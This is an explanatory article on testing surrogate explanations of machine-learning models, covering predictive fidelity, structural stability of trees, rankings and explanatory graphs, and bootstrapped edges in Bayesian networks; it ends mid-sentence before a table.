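# Testing whether a surrogate explanation is faithful: predictive fidelity and structural stability

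## Surrogate explanations, fidelity and stability

A surrogate explanation is a simple model, called the *surrogate*, that stands in for a complicated one to help explain how it arrives at its outputs. The complicated model, called the *target model*, is a trained model too large to read, such as a neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees. To build the surrogate, an analyst runs inputs through the target model, records the outputs, and fits a small model to these data, such as a short decision tree, a linear formula or a graph with a handful of nodes. The surrogate is often an *explanatory graph*, in which the nodes are features, concepts or components and the edges show which depends on which.

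Researchers check a surrogate explanation for two main properties. *Predictive fidelity* is how well it predicts the target model's outputs on inputs not used to build it. *Structural stability* is how little its nodes and edges change when it is rebuilt from new data or new queries. Most readers want an explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the target model reaches its outputs and not only what they are. Faithfulness is harder to measure than either fidelity or stability.

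The practice in its present form dates from the mid-1990s. Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks in the late 1980s, but many of their methods required particular network architectures or training procedures. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm without those requirements. TREPAN uses the network only to label inputs, and it grows a decision tree on those labels instead of the true ones. If fewer than 1,000 training examples are available for a split, it generates more inputs and labels them with the network to reach that number.

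A tree of this kind is a *global* surrogate, meant to match the target over the whole range of inputs. The method has hardly changed. The example code in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a network, collects its predicted labels and fits a tree of depth three to them. A *local* surrogate covers the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known method is LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It generates many altered copies of one input, runs them through the target model and weights each output by how close the copy is to the original. It then fits a linear model with a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted outputs, and those coefficients are the explanation. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a good local fit doesn't show that the explanation holds elsewhere in the input space. Global surrogates can smooth away distinct regimes, according to *Context-Adaptive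 Inference* (2026). If the target follows one rule for young patients and another for old ones, a small global model may blend the two into a rule that holds for neither.

### Predictive fidelity and its baseline

When the target model outputs labels, predictive fidelity is the percentage of held-out inputs on which the surrogate and the target output the same label. Craven and Shavlik measured it this way, and on a set of heart-disease records their surrogate trees agreed with the target network on 94.1% of test cases. The inputs must be held out because a large enough tree can reproduce any finite list of labels.

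A figure like 94.1% needs a baseline. Suppose the target outputs "negative" for 90% of patients. A surrogate that outputs "negative" for everybody, using no features, agrees with the target 90% of the time and explains nothing. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In the notation of *CKS*, a manual page for the PerMetrics software library, kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from the class frequencies alone. For the constant surrogate, p_o is 0.9 and p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0.

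Kappa falls as the classes become less balanced, even when the percentage of agreement stays the same, as the University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains. If surrogate and target each split their labels half and half and agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.8. If each outputs "negative" nine times in ten and they still agree on 90%, kappa is about 0.44. It therefore makes sense to report raw agreement, class frequencies and kappa together. Fidelity can also be calculated separately for each class, an approach that *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), records for unbalanced data. The constant surrogate would then score 100% on the negatives and 0% on the positives.

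The usual measure for numerical outputs is R², the share of the variance in the target's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It equals 1 − MSE/Var, where MSE is the mean squared difference between surrogate and target and Var is the variance of the target's outputs. A surrogate that always outputs the target's mean has an R² of 0, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that a negative value means a fit worse than a constant. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) describes a network that learned the curve y = x·sin(x), with some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data well (R² 0.98), but the linear surrogate failed completely, with an R² to the network of −0.01. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so tilting the line to improve the fit on one side worsens it equally on the other.

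### What "accurate" can mean

People call a surrogate accurate when it matches the target model's outputs, when it matches the truth (the actual diagnosis or price), or when it correctly describes how the target works. A surrogate can be accurate in one of these senses but not another, which is easy to miss because the same word is used for all three.

Craven and Shavlik reported how often the surrogate tree matched the true labels and how often it matched the network's outputs. On the heart data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a DNA task, recognising promoters, the tree matched the true label in 87.6% of cases but the network's label in only 85.7%, so it predicted the truth slightly better than it predicted the model it was supposed to explain. The accuracies of two classifiers cannot differ by more than the rate at which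 they disagree, so high fidelity keeps the surrogate's overall accuracy close to the target's. However, it does not show which cases they disagree on, and the 5.9% of heart patients on whom the tree and network disagreed could include most of the difficult ones.

Eshbaugh gives a more striking example, from predicting medical insurance costs. Measured against the true costs, a neural network had an R² of 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data had 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs had an R² of 0.92 against those outputs, but only 0.67 against the true costs. Anyone who used the surrogate as a readable summary of what drives insurance costs would have done better with the linear model fitted directly to the data. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing surrogates with simple models trained in this way.

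Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the part of its function that a linear surrogate misses. This explains why the surrogate scores below the network's 0.87, but not why it scores below the 0.78 of the linear model fitted to the data. If the network's errors had no linear trend in the inputs, the best linear fits to the network and to the data would be identical, and so would their scores. So either the errors do have such a trend, or the two linear models differed in how they were fitted or in the choice of test data. The four figures have no error bars, which makes it hard to tell which. The example shows that high fidelity and poor accuracy can occur together, but it doesn't show that a gap of this size is typical.

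Eshbaugh's test on California house prices also supports this distinction. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear surrogate on the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the surrogate's R² to the network was about 0.65, and its root-mean-square error on real prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the richest 10%, outside the training range, the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's, but the R² was still about 0.65, so this measure of fidelity did not reflect the reversal.

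The kind of accuracy that matters depends on the surrogate's purpose. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* treats accuracy against the truth as the key metric when the goal is to replace the network with a readable model. When the goal is to understand the network, a surrogate that corrects the network's mistakes is a bad one.

Faithfulness requires more than agreement on outputs, even perfect agreement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that for any random forest there is a single decision tree with the same output on every possible input. This tree has 100% predictive fidelity on any test, but it follows one path of questions, whereas the forest combines the votes of many trees. An auditor can use the single tree to find out exactly which applicants the forest rejects, but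 an engineer can learn very little from it about what will happen if one of the forest's trees is removed.

In practice, agreement is never checked on every possible input, which leaves more room for misleading explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that for any classifier one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated *attributions*, the scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. This is possible because the two classifiers can differ on *off-distribution inputs*, those unlike anything the target model was trained on. Surrogate methods often generate such inputs. TREPAN, for example, draws each feature from its own distribution, subject only to the splits already made, so it can combine values that never occur together in a real patient.

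### Comparing two graphs

Structural stability needs a measure of how far two graphs differ. The *structural Hamming distance* is the number of edges on which two graphs over the same nodes differ, or, as *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) puts it, the number that would have to change for one graph to match the other. The *Jaccard index* is the number of edges the graphs share, divided by the number found in either. Suppose that two runs of some method produce these graphs, with Y as the target model's output:

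| Edge | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| a→b | yes | yes |
| c→Y | yes | yes |
| b→Y | yes | no |
| a→Y | no | yes |

The graphs differ on two edges, so the distance is 2. Together they contain four distinct edges and share two of them, so the index is 0.5.

Neither number shows what the difference would mean to a user. The *parents* of a node are the nodes with an edge pointing directly into it. In graph A the parents of Y are b and c, and in graph B they are a and c. An *intervention* deliberately changes one input, concept or component while holding the rest fixed. Changing b should change the output if graph A is right, but not if graph B is right. A user is most likely to ask whether such a change would affect the output, and two misplaced edges are enough to reverse the answer.

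Papers also differ in how they count reversed edges. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) counts the edge types that do not match, so a reversed edge adds one to the distance. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), which uses a normalised version of the measure, counts a reversed edge twice. Distances from different papers are therefore not always comparable. The example above has no reversed edge, so its distance is 2 under either convention.

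A bigger problem is that dense graphs share many edges by chance. Five nodes allow 20 directed edges, since each node can point at four others. Two random sets of 5 edges share 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 edges on average, out of 8.75 found in either set, so the index is near 0.14. Two random sets of 15 share 11.25 out of 18.75, so the index is near 0.6. (Averaging the index itself over all possible draws gives 0.155 and 0.603.) An index of 0.6 would therefore be good evidence of stability for sparse graphs but no evidence of it for dense ones. The structural Hamming distance does not reflect this difference, because its average is 7.5 in both cases if a reversed edge counts twice.

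Petersen (2025), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, found the same effect in research on causal discovery, which tries to learn cause-and-effect graphs from data. She treated 1,000 random seven-edge graphs as estimates of a true graph with five nodes and eight edges. If edge direction is ignored, the median random graph had a precision of 0.86 (six of its seven edges were correct) and a recall of 0.75 (it contained six of the eight true edges). Those figures are not far from what established algorithms achieve on simulated data.

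Distances can be misleading when graphs are sparse. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a benchmark graph with 20 nodes and 25 edges. A graph with no edges differs from it on 25 of 400 possible entries, a normalised distance of 0.0625, which is lower than that of every method in the comparison. In a stability test, two nearly empty graphs will therefore always be close by this measure.

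Petersen's remedy is a negative control, the score that random guessing would obtain. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) applies it to an algorithm by generating a random graph with the same number of edges as each estimated graph and reporting how often the random graph is at least as close to the true graph. The same control works for comparing two runs of a surrogate method, with the graph from one run replacing the true graph. It would not detect a procedure that returned the same graph whatever the data, which is the structural counterpart of the surrogate that always outputs "negative". Such a procedure would have an index of 1 on every comparison and would easily score better than the random graphs.

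### What can be redrawn

"Built again" can mean several things, and a stability figure is hard to interpret until one knows which of them happened.

- The queries. Many methods generate the inputs they put to the target model, and another run generates different ones. The target stays fixed, so any change in the surrogate is *query variability* (statistics papers call it Monte Carlo variability). Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because of the proximity weights; *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More queries reduce it, and for trees a sample-size test can estimate how many are enough.
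- The dataset. A different sample of patients would have produced a different graph. New patients are expensive, so analysts use the *bootstrap*: they draw new datasets of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and repeat the analysis on each. The share of these datasets in which an edge returns is its bootstrap frequency.
- The target model's own training. A new random seed or a new training sample yields a new target, perhaps with the same accuracy. The surrogate may then change because the thing it explains has changed. Dembinsky and colleagues for this reason decline to require the same explanation from separately trained models, which can reach the same predictions by different reasoning.
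- The choices in the pipeline, such as the depth of a tree, the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the threshold at which an edge counts. Repeating the run leaves these as they were. Somebody has to vary them deliberately.

A million queries can bring query variability close to zero without affecting anything else on the list, so a tree that stays the same under fresh queries may still change substantially under the bootstrap.

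### How the evaluation literature catalogues these tests

Dembinsky and colleagues screened 866 papers in full, kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and grouped the proposals into 41 metrics, all computable without human subjects. "White-box surrogates" are one of their five types of explanation. Eighteen of the metrics directly address Fidelity, which they define broadly to include whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Only two address Consistency, meaning that repeated evaluation gives the same explanation. One of these repeats the run with the same settings, and the other varies the settings. The reviewers suggest that Consistency has few metrics because it is straightforward to quantify. That may be true for a list of feature weights, but it is less straightforward for graphs because they can overlap by chance.

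For surrogates, the review separates *output faithfulness* (predictive fidelity) from *internal faithfulness*, which is whether the surrogate and target justify their outputs in the same way. It lists 34 references for output faithfulness and 3 for internal faithfulness. The imbalance is large, although these references are papers that proposed a version of the metric, so the counts are a poor guide to how often it is used. The online catalogue hosted by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also describes a test that perturbs each input slightly and checks whether the surrogate and target still agree as well as before. All of these are useful partly because many methods optimise output agreement while building the surrogate, which makes a high score on that measure weak evidence.

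There are two main tests of internal faithfulness. One applies an attribution method such as SHAP to both the surrogate and the target and measures how far their most important features overlap. The other generates counterfactuals, small changes to an input that would alter the output, and compares those. Despite the name, neither test establishes that the models work the same way internally, because counterfactuals depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, as does SHAP in its model-agnostic form. The single tree compiled from a random forest would pass both tests perfectly, given the same inputs and settings, although it works quite differently inside. The tests can detect a surrogate that agrees with the target on ordinary inputs but differs on altered ones.

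The most direct way to check a surrogate would be to compare it with a known correct answer. The catalogue has two metrics that make this kind of comparison, but Dembinsky and colleagues assign neither to surrogates. They suspect this is because it is hard to name a single correct surrogate when several equivalent ones may exist.

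## Decision trees trained to imitate a classifier

An imitation tree, like those TREPAN produced, is a small decision tree trained on a target model's labels. To build one, an analyst first generates inputs. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) start from real records, add a little random noise to each number and occasionally move a categorical value to a neighbouring category. The target, a random forest in their experiments, then gives every new input a probability for each class, and a standard algorithm grows a tree on the results.

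The algorithm works from the top down and never revises a choice. At each node it compares the available splits, such as "radius above 16", and keeps the one that leaves the two branches purest. The usual measure of impurity is the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A node with equal numbers of benign and malignant tumours has an index of 0.5, and a split into two branches that are each 90% one class lowers it to 0.18. If splitting the root on radius gives 0.180 and splitting it on perimeter gives 0.181, another batch of random inputs could easily reverse the order and put perimeter there instead. Every later split depends on which inputs reached its branch, so one reversal near the top can change much of the tree below it.

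The forest is the same throughout, so this is query variability. Unlike ordinary sampling error, query variability can be reduced without recruiting more patients, because the forest can label as many inputs as the analyst has time to generate.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that a tree meant to explain the forest needs a reproducible structure, but a tree that replaces the forest does not, because it correctly explains its own predictions even when its structure is partly accidental.

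### Testing one split at a time

The method in *Approximation Trees* makes more queries when the leading candidate splits are close. At each node, it estimates for every rival split the probability that a fresh batch of inputs would rank that rival above the current best. If these probabilities add up to more than a set tolerance, it generates more inputs and tests again. Since two splits can be practically indistinguishable, the method limits the number of inputs per node and chooses the current best split when it reaches that limit.

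Zhou, Zhou and Hooker tried this on eight datasets, with a tolerance of 10% and a limit of 500,000 inputs per node. For each dataset they trained one forest of 200 trees and built 100 imitation trees with up to five levels of splits. They compared these with 100 trees, each grown from a single batch of inputs nine times the size of the training set. On a breast cancer dataset, the single-batch method produced 99 different trees in 100 runs. With the test, 100 runs produced 6 different trees, and the most common appeared 69 times. The improvement was much smaller on a dataset about cars, where the number of different trees fell from 70 to 41 and the most common appeared 13 times.

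The single batch for the breast cancer data contained 3,150 inputs, far fewer than the test could draw at one node. The authors expected the single-batch method to behave similarly if it had as many inputs at each node. The benefit therefore comes from the extra queries, and the test determines how many each split needs.

A split can require a surprisingly large number of inputs. One of the eight datasets came from 836 people who had answered an 88-item questionnaire about depression. The most common tree, which appeared in 86 of 100 runs, needed at most five questions per person and agreed with the forest 90% of the time, but some splits still reached the limit of 500,000 inputs. Whole trees are also harder to reproduce than single splits. Five levels allow 31 splits, and if each had an independent 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur in only about 20% of runs (0.95³¹).

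### Comparing whole trees

A split-by-split test works only for surrogates that grow by splitting. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, developed a test that compares finished surrogates, whatever their form. For trees, it has the following steps:

1. Generate many batches of inputs, label them with the target and grow one candidate tree on each.
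2. Group the candidates by structure. Two trees belong together if they use the same feature at every split, even if their thresholds differ.
3. Put n new queries to the target and measure each candidate's average loss, meaning how badly it predicts the target's labels. The tree with the lowest loss represents its group.
4. Compare the best representative with each of its rivals, and increase n if a repeat might well produce a different winner.

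The last step depends on two quantities. The gap d is the rival's average loss minus the best tree's. The variance σ² describes how much the difference between their losses varies from one input to another. A gap averaged over n queries has a variance of σ²/n. A repeat with n fresh queries has an error of the same size, so the difference between the two measured gaps has a variance of 2σ²/n. Using a normal approximation, the probability that the rival wins the repeat falls below the accepted risk once the sample size n′ satisfies

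n′ > 2Z²σ²/d²,

where Z is the normal cut-off for that risk, 1.645 for 5%.

If σ = 0.3 and d = 0.01, the rival would win a repeat about 23% of the time with 1,000 queries. Reducing this to 5% takes 2 × 1.645² × 0.3² / 0.01², or about 4,900 queries. Halving the gap would quadruple the number needed, to about 19,500.

With many rivals, the test adds up each one's chance of winning the repeat, which gives an upper bound on the risk that any of them wins (a Bonferroni correction). If ten rivals were all 0.01 behind with the same σ, the test could allow each a risk of only 0.5%, and the number of queries required would rise to about 11,900.

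If the total risk is too high, the procedure raises n, generates new candidates and new queries, and repeats the test. It stops when the test passes or n reaches a cap. If it reaches the cap without passing, it returns the current best tree, but without the intended assurance that a repeat run would give the same result. With σ = 0.3 and a single rival, a cap of 100,000 lets the test pass only if the gap is at least about 0.0022.

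The procedure can only choose structures that appear among its candidates. In the paper's experiments, ten candidate trees were enough to work well, but a surrogate written as a mathematical formula needed at least 10,000 candidates.

### The breast cancer experiment

Zhou, Xu and Hooker used a dataset of 569 breast masses, with 30 numerical features describing the cell nuclei in an image of each. They trained one random forest and ran the procedure on it 100 times with different random queries, starting from 1,000 queries and stopping at 100,000. The trees had a maximum depth of three, and the accepted risk was 5%. For comparison, they also recorded the tree structures produced when the number of queries stayed at 1,000.

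The most common tree structure appeared in 11% of runs without the procedure and in 94% of runs with it. The authors repeated the experiment with two other kinds of surrogate, *falling rule lists* (if-then rules in order of decreasing risk) and *symbolic regression* (a search for a short formula that fits the target's outputs). They also used a second dataset, which records the shape, margin and density of 961 masses found by mammography, along with each patient's age.

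| Dataset | Surrogate | Commonest structure without the procedure | Commonest structure with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Decision tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Falling rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Symbolic regression | 48% | 95% |
| Mammographic mass | Decision tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammographic mass | Falling rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammographic mass | Symbolic regression | 66% | 83% |

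In five of the six rows, the procedure settled on the structure that was already most common in the short runs. The exception was the rule list for the mammography data, where one list rose from 19% of the short runs to 94%, while the most common one fell from 21% to 1%. Taking the most frequent result of many short runs is therefore not a reliable substitute for using more queries.

In these percentages, any difference in structure counts as a complete mismatch. The two most common trees for the mammography data (44% and 20%) differ only in the age band used by one split at the bottom. The two most common trees for the breast cancer data have different roots but use the same four features. A measure that gave credit for partial agreement would make the results without the procedure look more stable.

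Deeper trees are harder to stabilize. A full tree of depth three has seven splits, and 30 features can be assigned to them in 30⁷, or about 22 billion, ways. A tree of depth seven has up to 127 splits, and many candidates predict almost equally well. At that depth, the procedure added no visible stability on the breast cancer data because it needed more queries than the cap allowed.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also ran the earlier split-by-split test on these data, and its most common tree appeared in only 14% of runs. They suggest that making choices in sequence makes it harder to control for multiple comparisons. However, the 2018 paper reported 69% for the same method on the same dataset, even with deeper trees and a stricter rule that counted trees as the same only if their thresholds matched too. The experiments differed in the limit on queries and the noise used to generate them, so the 14%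 may partly reflect the setup.

As far as the evidence goes, stabilising the trees did not make them more faithful to the forest. Zhou, Xu and Hooker report how often each structure appeared, but not how well the surrogates predicted the forest with and without stabilisation. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker did measure agreement in 2018. On the datasets with two classes, stabilised trees, single-batch trees and ordinary trees each agreed with the forest on more than 80% of cases at almost any classification threshold, and they saw no significant difference between the three. The 99 different trees for the breast cancer data therefore described the same forest with much the same predictive fidelity.

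*φ-Table* (2025) finds a similar pattern with a linear surrogate that approximates a random forest using the forest's five most important features. Increasing the sample from 100 to 300 inputs narrowed the confidence intervals and generally made the coefficients more stable under bootstrap resampling. Fidelity changed little because it depended mainly on how well a linear function of those five features could approximate the forest.

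### Interchangeable features

The breast cancer tree that reached 94% has worst radius at its root, worst perimeter at both splits on the next level, and worst area and worst concave points below. ("Worst" refers to the largest values among the nuclei in an image.) The runner-up has perimeter at the root and radius further down. A circle's radius determines its perimeter and area, so a threshold on any one of them is equivalent to a threshold on another. Nuclei are not perfect circles, but the three measurements are still nearly interchangeable.

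This explains why the trees were unstable at first and why more queries made them stable. Trees that swap one size measurement for another have almost the same loss, so d is small, and with 1,000 queries the choice between them is largely chance. With enough queries, even a tiny difference in loss determines which tree is chosen. The 94% is good evidence that one structure fits this forest slightly better than its rivals, but a doctor would be wrong to infer from it that the forest relies on radius much more than on perimeter. Each split uses exactly one feature, so a tree cannot show that two features were nearly tied.

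The winner also depends on how the analyst generates the queries. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that trees of depth three were more stable when they drew each feature independently, ignoring the correlations between features. They explain that independent draws explore more of the input space and so make rival trees easier to tell apart. But the differences may lie in off-distribution inputs, such as a large radius with a small perimeter, and the forest's output on such inputs can settle which feature goes at the root.

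All of these runs used a single forest. Neither paper shows what happens to the tree if the forest is retrained, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker describe the variability from retraining as irreducible without more training data. If the next forest slightly favours perimeter, the procedure will find a different tree and reproduce it just as reliably.

Some evidence of how often such preferences change comes from feature rankings rather than trees. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 gradient-boosted models on the same breast cancer dataset and ranked each model's features by their SHAP attributions. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance.

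Some of this instability comes from the data, because each random seed also changed the split between training and test sets, so the SHAP values came from different patients. With both sets fixed and only the seed varied, the share of feature pairs that swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons fell from 37% to 23%, so retraining alone still reversed the order of many pairs.

A further experiment separates the two kinds of variability more directly. Twenty neural networks were trained on these data, and perimeter and area swapped places in 40% of comparisons. The two features never swapped when the SHAP values of a single network were recomputed 20 times with different random background samples. For this pair, the order therefore depended on which network was explained rather than on the background sample.

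Instability requires features that are both correlated and similar in importance. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but they swapped in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important than the other.

### A formal conflict

Caraker and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about feature rankings, using three definitions:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
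- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

They call a ranking faithful if it matches the attribution scores, which they take as correct. This is narrower than the usual meaning. Their theorem's only assumption, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first feature the larger attribution and another model gives the second the larger attribution.

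Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it places j first for every model, so it is not faithful for the model in which k has the larger attribution.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If two models order two features differently, a single ranking cannot match both. The theorem matters in practice only if the assumption holds, and the authors argue that it does when the data and the training algorithm treat the correlated features symmetrically. Part of that argument is informal, as they acknowledge, and real features are rarely exact substitutes. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the order changes, so the evidence of its practical importance comes from experiments like the one with perimeter and area.

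The theorem defines stability across different models, so it does not rule out a stable imitation tree for one fixed forest. It does suggest that if retrained forests disagree about two features and the tree must choose between them, the tree can either change to match each forest or stay the same and misrepresent some of them.

The obvious solution is to give up completeness and report that radius, perimeter and area form a group whose internal order is arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues also recommend averaging the attributions over many retrained models. On the breast cancer data, averages over 25 models still disagreed about the order of perimeter and area 30% of the time, and averages over 50 never did. But there were only 50 models in total, so if they were drawn without replacement, every average over 50 was the same average. And even a stable average describes what the training procedure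 tends to produce, while a patient or loan applicant usually wants an explanation of the one model that made the decision.

### The same instability in LIME

LIME also has to choose between similar features. It often uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. One way to fit LASSO is to add features one at a time, each time picking the one most correlated with the remaining error. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, applied LIME 100 times to one prediction of a 500-tree forest trained on the breast cancer data. Each run generated 1,000 inputs and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

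Their solution is to apply the same kind of sample-size test each time LIME adds a feature. As before, the number of queries needs a cap, because if the target is exactly linear near the input and gives two features equal coefficients, no number of queries will separate them.

How consistent this method is across runs depends on whether the order of the features counts. In the comparison by Zhou, Xu and Hooker, it produced the same ordered list of five features in 93% of runs on the breast cancer data, and the other 7% selected the same features but with two of them swapped. On the mammography data, the most common ordered list appeared in only 55% of runs, but 81% of runs selected the same five features.

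In the experiments in *GLIME* (2023), LIME was more stable without its proximity weights, especially when the neighbourhood was small, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make it robust to sampling noise. A likely reason is that a small neighbourhood gives most of the generated inputs almost no weight, so only a few of them determine the fit. A version that samples the inputs differently needed fewer of them for comparable stability.

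LIME can also appear almost perfectly stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares three kinds of local surrogate on eight datasets, with a neural network as the target. The measure of stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that the feature weights are proportional. Ordinary linear LIME scored at least 0.98 on every dataset, but its fidelity was often poor:

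| Dataset | Linear LIME: stability | Linear LIME: fidelity (R²) | Neural decision tree: stability | Neural decision tree: fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Ames housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |

A neural decision tree replaces a tree's hard thresholds with gradual ones, so it can fit more complicated shapes. Its authors attribute much of the linear models' stability to their inflexibility. That seems right for the California data, since a straight line can miss most of the target's behaviour in the same way every time. On the Ames data, however, the linear surrogate was both more stable and more accurate, so greater stability does not always mean lower accuracy.

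These high scores are consistent with the instability that Zhou, Hooker and Wang found, because cosine similarity is insensitive to changes in the smaller weights. Suppose one run gives a weight of 1 to feature a and 0.1 to feature b, and another gives the same weights to features a and c. The cosine similarity is 0.99, but the Jaccard index of the selected features is only 1/3, since the explanations share one feature out of three.

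For text, whether an explanation counts as stable can depend entirely on the similarity measure. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, replaced words in a document with similar ones, kept only changes that left the target's predicted class the same, and looked for large changes in LIME's explanation. In one example, a patient complains of heartburn and says "I vomit a lot". Changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" left "heartburn" as the most important word but reordered the words below it. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.90 by a weighted Jaccard index but 0.10 by the paper's version of Kendall's tau, which counts the positions at which two lists differ.

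They repeated the search with nine measures on two datasets, in batches of 50 documents. When an explanation counted as unstable if its similarity to the original fell below 50%, 2% of explanations for the medical data were unstable by the weighted Jaccard index, 98% by the ordinary Jaccard index and 100% by Kendall's tau. The measure also guided the choice of replacement words, so these figures are not based on the same pairs of explanations. In the heartburn example, the scores are for a single pair, and they differ almost as much.

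Some of the apparent instability comes from the test itself. Once "puked" has replaced "vomit" in the document, LIME cannot list "vomit" in its explanation, and a measure that requires exact matches counts this as a change. Burger and colleagues therefore propose measures that give partial credit when a synonym replaces the original word.

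## Bootstrapped edges in learned Bayesian networks

More queries can stabilise an imitation tree, but they don't help with a graph learned from a fixed set of records, such as 500 patient files. Analysts usually bootstrap the records instead and count how often each edge reappears. Researchers developed this method on Bayesian networks and discovered many of its weaknesses there.

A *Bayesian network* combines a graph with a set of probabilities. Each node is a variable, and the edges are arrows that never form a loop. Given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of all the others except those that its own arrows eventually lead to. The probability of a complete record is therefore a product with one factor for each variable:

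P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

For the chain a → b → c, this gives P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b). The arrows describe dependence in the data. Reading them as causes also requires assuming that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones, and that no two influences cancel out exactly. If one of the variables is a target model's output, the network can serve as an explanatory graph for that model. Researchers have explained a language model's classifications with a causal graph whose nodes are concepts.

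### Learning the graph

Some methods score candidate graphs and search for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood of the data minus ½ ln N for each parameter in the network, where N is the number of records. An extra edge never worsens the fit, so without the penalty the densest graphs would score highest. With 300 records, a new parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.85. Because there are far too many graphs to score them all, a greedy search starts from one graph, repeatedly adds, removes or reverses whichever edge improves the score most, and stops when no change improves it. Other methods, including the PC algorithm, test which variables are independent of each other and draw the edges accordingly.

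No amount of observational data can distinguish between some graphs. For example, a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c all imply that a and c are related but become independent once b is known, and BIC gives all three the same score.

The graph a → b ← c implies a different pattern of dependence. Suppose b is an alarm that goes off when either of two unrelated faults, a and c, occurs. If the alarm is ringing and one fault is absent, the other must be present, so the faults become dependent once we know the alarm is ringing. Learning algorithms can detect this pattern in data, and it is the main way they determine the direction of an arrow.

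Graphs that imply the same independences are *equivalent*. They connect the same pairs of nodes, but some of their arrows may point in opposite directions. One summary graph can represent them all, with an arrow where they agree on the direction and a plain line where they don't. A stability test should compare these summaries, because otherwise two runs could differ in the direction of an arrow when the data can't determine it.

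### Edge frequencies as confidence

Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner applied the bootstrap to this problem in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (1999). Their gene-expression data covered thousands of genes but included at most a few hundred measurements. That was too little data to learn a whole network, but perhaps enough to identify some of its edges.

Friedman and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, learned a network from each sample and converted it to the summary graph of its equivalent set. An edge's bootstrap frequency measures its structural stability, because it estimates the probability that the same learning procedure would find the edge in a new dataset of the same size. They wanted to know whether this frequency also indicates that the edge is real, which they could only test by simulating data from known networks.

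They used three networks. One was "alarm", a standard benchmark with 37 variables and 46 edges. They had learned the other two from real data, one describing 76 genes (140 edges) and the other describing the words in newsgroup messages (100 variables, 350 edges). They simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 records from each network and classified an edge as real if its frequency exceeded a threshold. Most errors were missed edges, and false edges were usually fewer than correct ones.

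The best threshold varied between datasets. On the alarm data, 0.8 gave few false edges and a reasonable number of correct ones. On the newsgroup data, hardly any edges reached 0.8, but a threshold of 0.65 still gave few false ones. Friedman and colleagues could not explain the difference. It makes choosing a threshold hard for real data, where the true network is unknown.

Two variables are *Markov neighbours* if an edge joins them or if both are parents of the same variable. Friedman and colleagues found that these relationships were recovered more reliably than individual edges, probably because they depend less on getting the directions right.

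The companion paper, *On the Application of The Bootstrap for Computing Confidence Measures*, gives error counts for the alarm network. It also compares the bootstrap with an ideal that is only possible in a simulation, in which every graph comes from a completely new dataset. With greedy search and a threshold of 0.75, the averages were as follows:

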